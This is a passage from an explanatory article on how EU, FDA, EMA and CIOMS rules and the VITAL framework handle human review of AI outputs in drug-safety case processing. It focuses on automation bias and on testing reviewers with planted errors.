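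Article 22 of another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated score had in practice decided the outcome, even though a person formally made the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that making overseers aware of automation bias wouldn't by itself take a decision outside Article 22. A seriousness label is unlikely to fall under that article, which concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the person. But the court's approach would suit drug safety well, because a reviewer with the authority to decide makes no real decision when accepting a label without checking it.

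### A draft about operators in drug factories

Annex 22 is a proposed addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers AI used in making medicines and their active substances, and does not apply to pharmacovigilance. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, has also published the draft as *Annex 22*. The draft had still not been adopted on 5 August 2026, according to *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

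The draft comes closest to addressing whether reviewers must be monitored. Under the draft, when a model informs a human operator's decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model, the company should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process" and keep records of the human review. Depending on the risk and how well the company has tested the model, this may mean consistently reviewing or testing every output.

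Medicine manufacturers already have to monitor some manual work. The existing EU annex on sterile medicines requires people who inspect vials by eye to requalify at least once a year, using samples with known defects. The test must take into account difficult conditions such as fatigue. Inspectors of medicine factories already expect this requalification, which closely resembles planting errors among AI outputs to test the people reviewing them.

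However, the draft calls for monitoring the operator where the company has reduced its testing of the model, so a company with a thoroughly tested model might conclude that its operators don't need monitoring. Yet operators may be most likely to miss errors when the model is nearly always right. The draft partly makes up for this gap by requiring the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

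The draft would also be an awkward fit for current case-processing tools, because it excludes language models from critical manufacturing uses and allows them elsewhere only if qualified staff take responsibility for the outputs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing that exclusion. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency planned a workshop on the draft for 30 June and 1 July 2026, after companies argued for allowing generative AI.

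### What guidance adds

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI that informs regulatory decisions about medicines would be non-binding even in final form. It describes how to establish that an AI model is credible enough for a particular use, with more evidence for riskier uses. Risk depends on two factors:

- **Model influence** is how much the AI's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence.
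- **Decision consequence** is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Overtrust affects the first factor, model influence. Suppose a company's procedure requires a reviewer to read the source documents before she confirms a seriousness label. If she follows it, the AI has little influence, since she also has the email, the attachments and her own judgment. If she accepts the label without opening anything, the AI's output is practically the only evidence. A company that relies on human review to justify a low risk rating should therefore know how often its reviewers catch a wrong label. FDA's two factors don't include reviewer performance, but it is hard to estimate model influence accurately without it.

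EMA's reflection paper of September 2024 is also non-binding. It allows a relatively flexible approach in pharmacovigilance, in which models that classify reports can keep learning from new ones. The company remains responsible for validating the model, monitoring and documenting its performance, and including it in the pharmacovigilance system. The paper's passage on pharmacovigilance doesn't address the performance of reviewers.

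The two agencies came closer to addressing reviewer monitoring in January 2026, when they jointly published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. The principles also cover medicines already on the market. Under one of them, companies should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. That is the right thing to test, but the principles are a few lines each and don't specify a measure.

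CIOMS goes furthest on human review, although its guidance is voluntary. Durand (2025) stressed in the November slides *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* that the report's authors alone are responsible for its views. The draft had drawn more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations. CIOMS published the final version on 4 December 2025, and its *Working Group XIV* page lists the group's work as concluded.

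In its chapter on human oversight, CIOMS recommends applying the principles of quality assurance to the oversight itself. Quality staff should understand the company's oversight strategy well enough to make sure people carry it out adequately. Where a company uses generative AI, CIOMS wants evidence that the process is effective and stays dependable even when the AI's output is wrong. To show that, a company would probably have to give its reviewers some wrong outputs, and CIOMS suggests exercises with planted errors.

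CIOMS also expects a company to document its testing plan and acceptance criteria, but it lets the company choose what to measure, how many errors to use and what result is good enough, so a company could say it was following CIOMS whether its catch rate was 60% or 95%.

| Document | Status | Human oversight required? | Automation bias named? | Proof that reviewers catch AI errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
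| EU pharmacovigilance rules and GVP | Binding law and official guidance | Trained staff, but no rule specific to AI | No | General quality checks and audits only |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | No explicit requirement |
| Annex 22 | Draft, manufacturing only | Yes, for some uses | No | Operator monitoring where model testing is reduced |
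| FDA, January 2025 | Published as a draft, non-binding | Depends on the use | Not among the two risk factors | No set measure |
| EMA, September 2024 | Non-binding reflection paper | Human-centred approach | Not in the passage on drug safety | Model monitoring, no set measure for reviewers |
| EMA and FDA, January 2026 | Non-binding principles | Human-centred design | No | Assessment of the whole system, no set measure |
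| CIOMS, December 2025 | Voluntary | Yes, as a rule | Yes | Quality assurance of oversight, no set measure |

### Treating human review as a control to be tested

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, November 2026) takes a more explicit approach. The paper, from AstraZeneca, IQVIA, NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine, proposes a framework for validating AI agents in clinical development and trial operations. It isn't an official document and doesn't cover pharmacovigilance, but its treatment of human review would carry over easily to that field.

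Under VITAL, a company first rates the risk of the AI use itself, before accounting for human review. It then treats human review as a control, like a restriction on which databases the AI agent can open, and must validate that the control works before lowering its estimate of the remaining risk. By contrast, companies often call an AI system low-risk because a person checks its output.

The first rating comes from a formula:

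R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

A is a rating from 1 to 10 of how much the agent does on its own. The multipliers start at 1 and rise as errors become harder to undo, harder to trace or more dangerous to patients. Risk is moderate for an overall score from 5 up to 10, and high from 10 up to 20.

Suppose a company applied this scoring to seriousness labels. A tool that recommends a label for a person to decide on gets an A of 5. If all three multipliers are 1.25, the score is 9.8, or moderate. But if reviewers accept the labels without reading them, the tool is in effect deciding alone. An agent that carries out approved actions by itself gets an A of 7, which raises the score to 13.7, or high. The company therefore gets a lower score for having human review before anyone has tested that review. VITAL tells companies to rate what an agent could do, rather than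 what its normal workflow allows, but this refers to the agent's tools and permissions, not the reviewers' habits.

Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are only illustrative. When they compressed the multipliers, three of their four example uses dropped into a lower risk category.

Their account of what makes a review effective is more useful than the score. The reviewer needs enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm, and she must be able to see the failure at the point where she is supposed to intervene. Someone who sees only a finished recommendation may reject it if it looks implausible, but she can't tell that the agent failed to retrieve a document three steps earlier. The physician who read the migraine patient's narrative was in this position, because the hospital stay was already missing from it.

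The previous reviewer is a harder case. She had the authority to change the label and could open the form with one click. Officially, she might have had enough time too. VITAL's conditions are necessary for a good review, but a reviewer can meet them all and still accept a wrong label.

In their framework, Burugupalli and colleagues recommend testing human review for higher-risk agents and logging reviewers' edits, overrides and rejections. They don't set a pass mark or report a trial with reviewers. They developed the framework from 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts, and its four applications are worked examples. A drug safety department that adopted it would have to choose its own test, such as whether reviewers catch at least 38 of 50 planted errors, and justify that threshold to inspectors, who have no official figure to compare it with.
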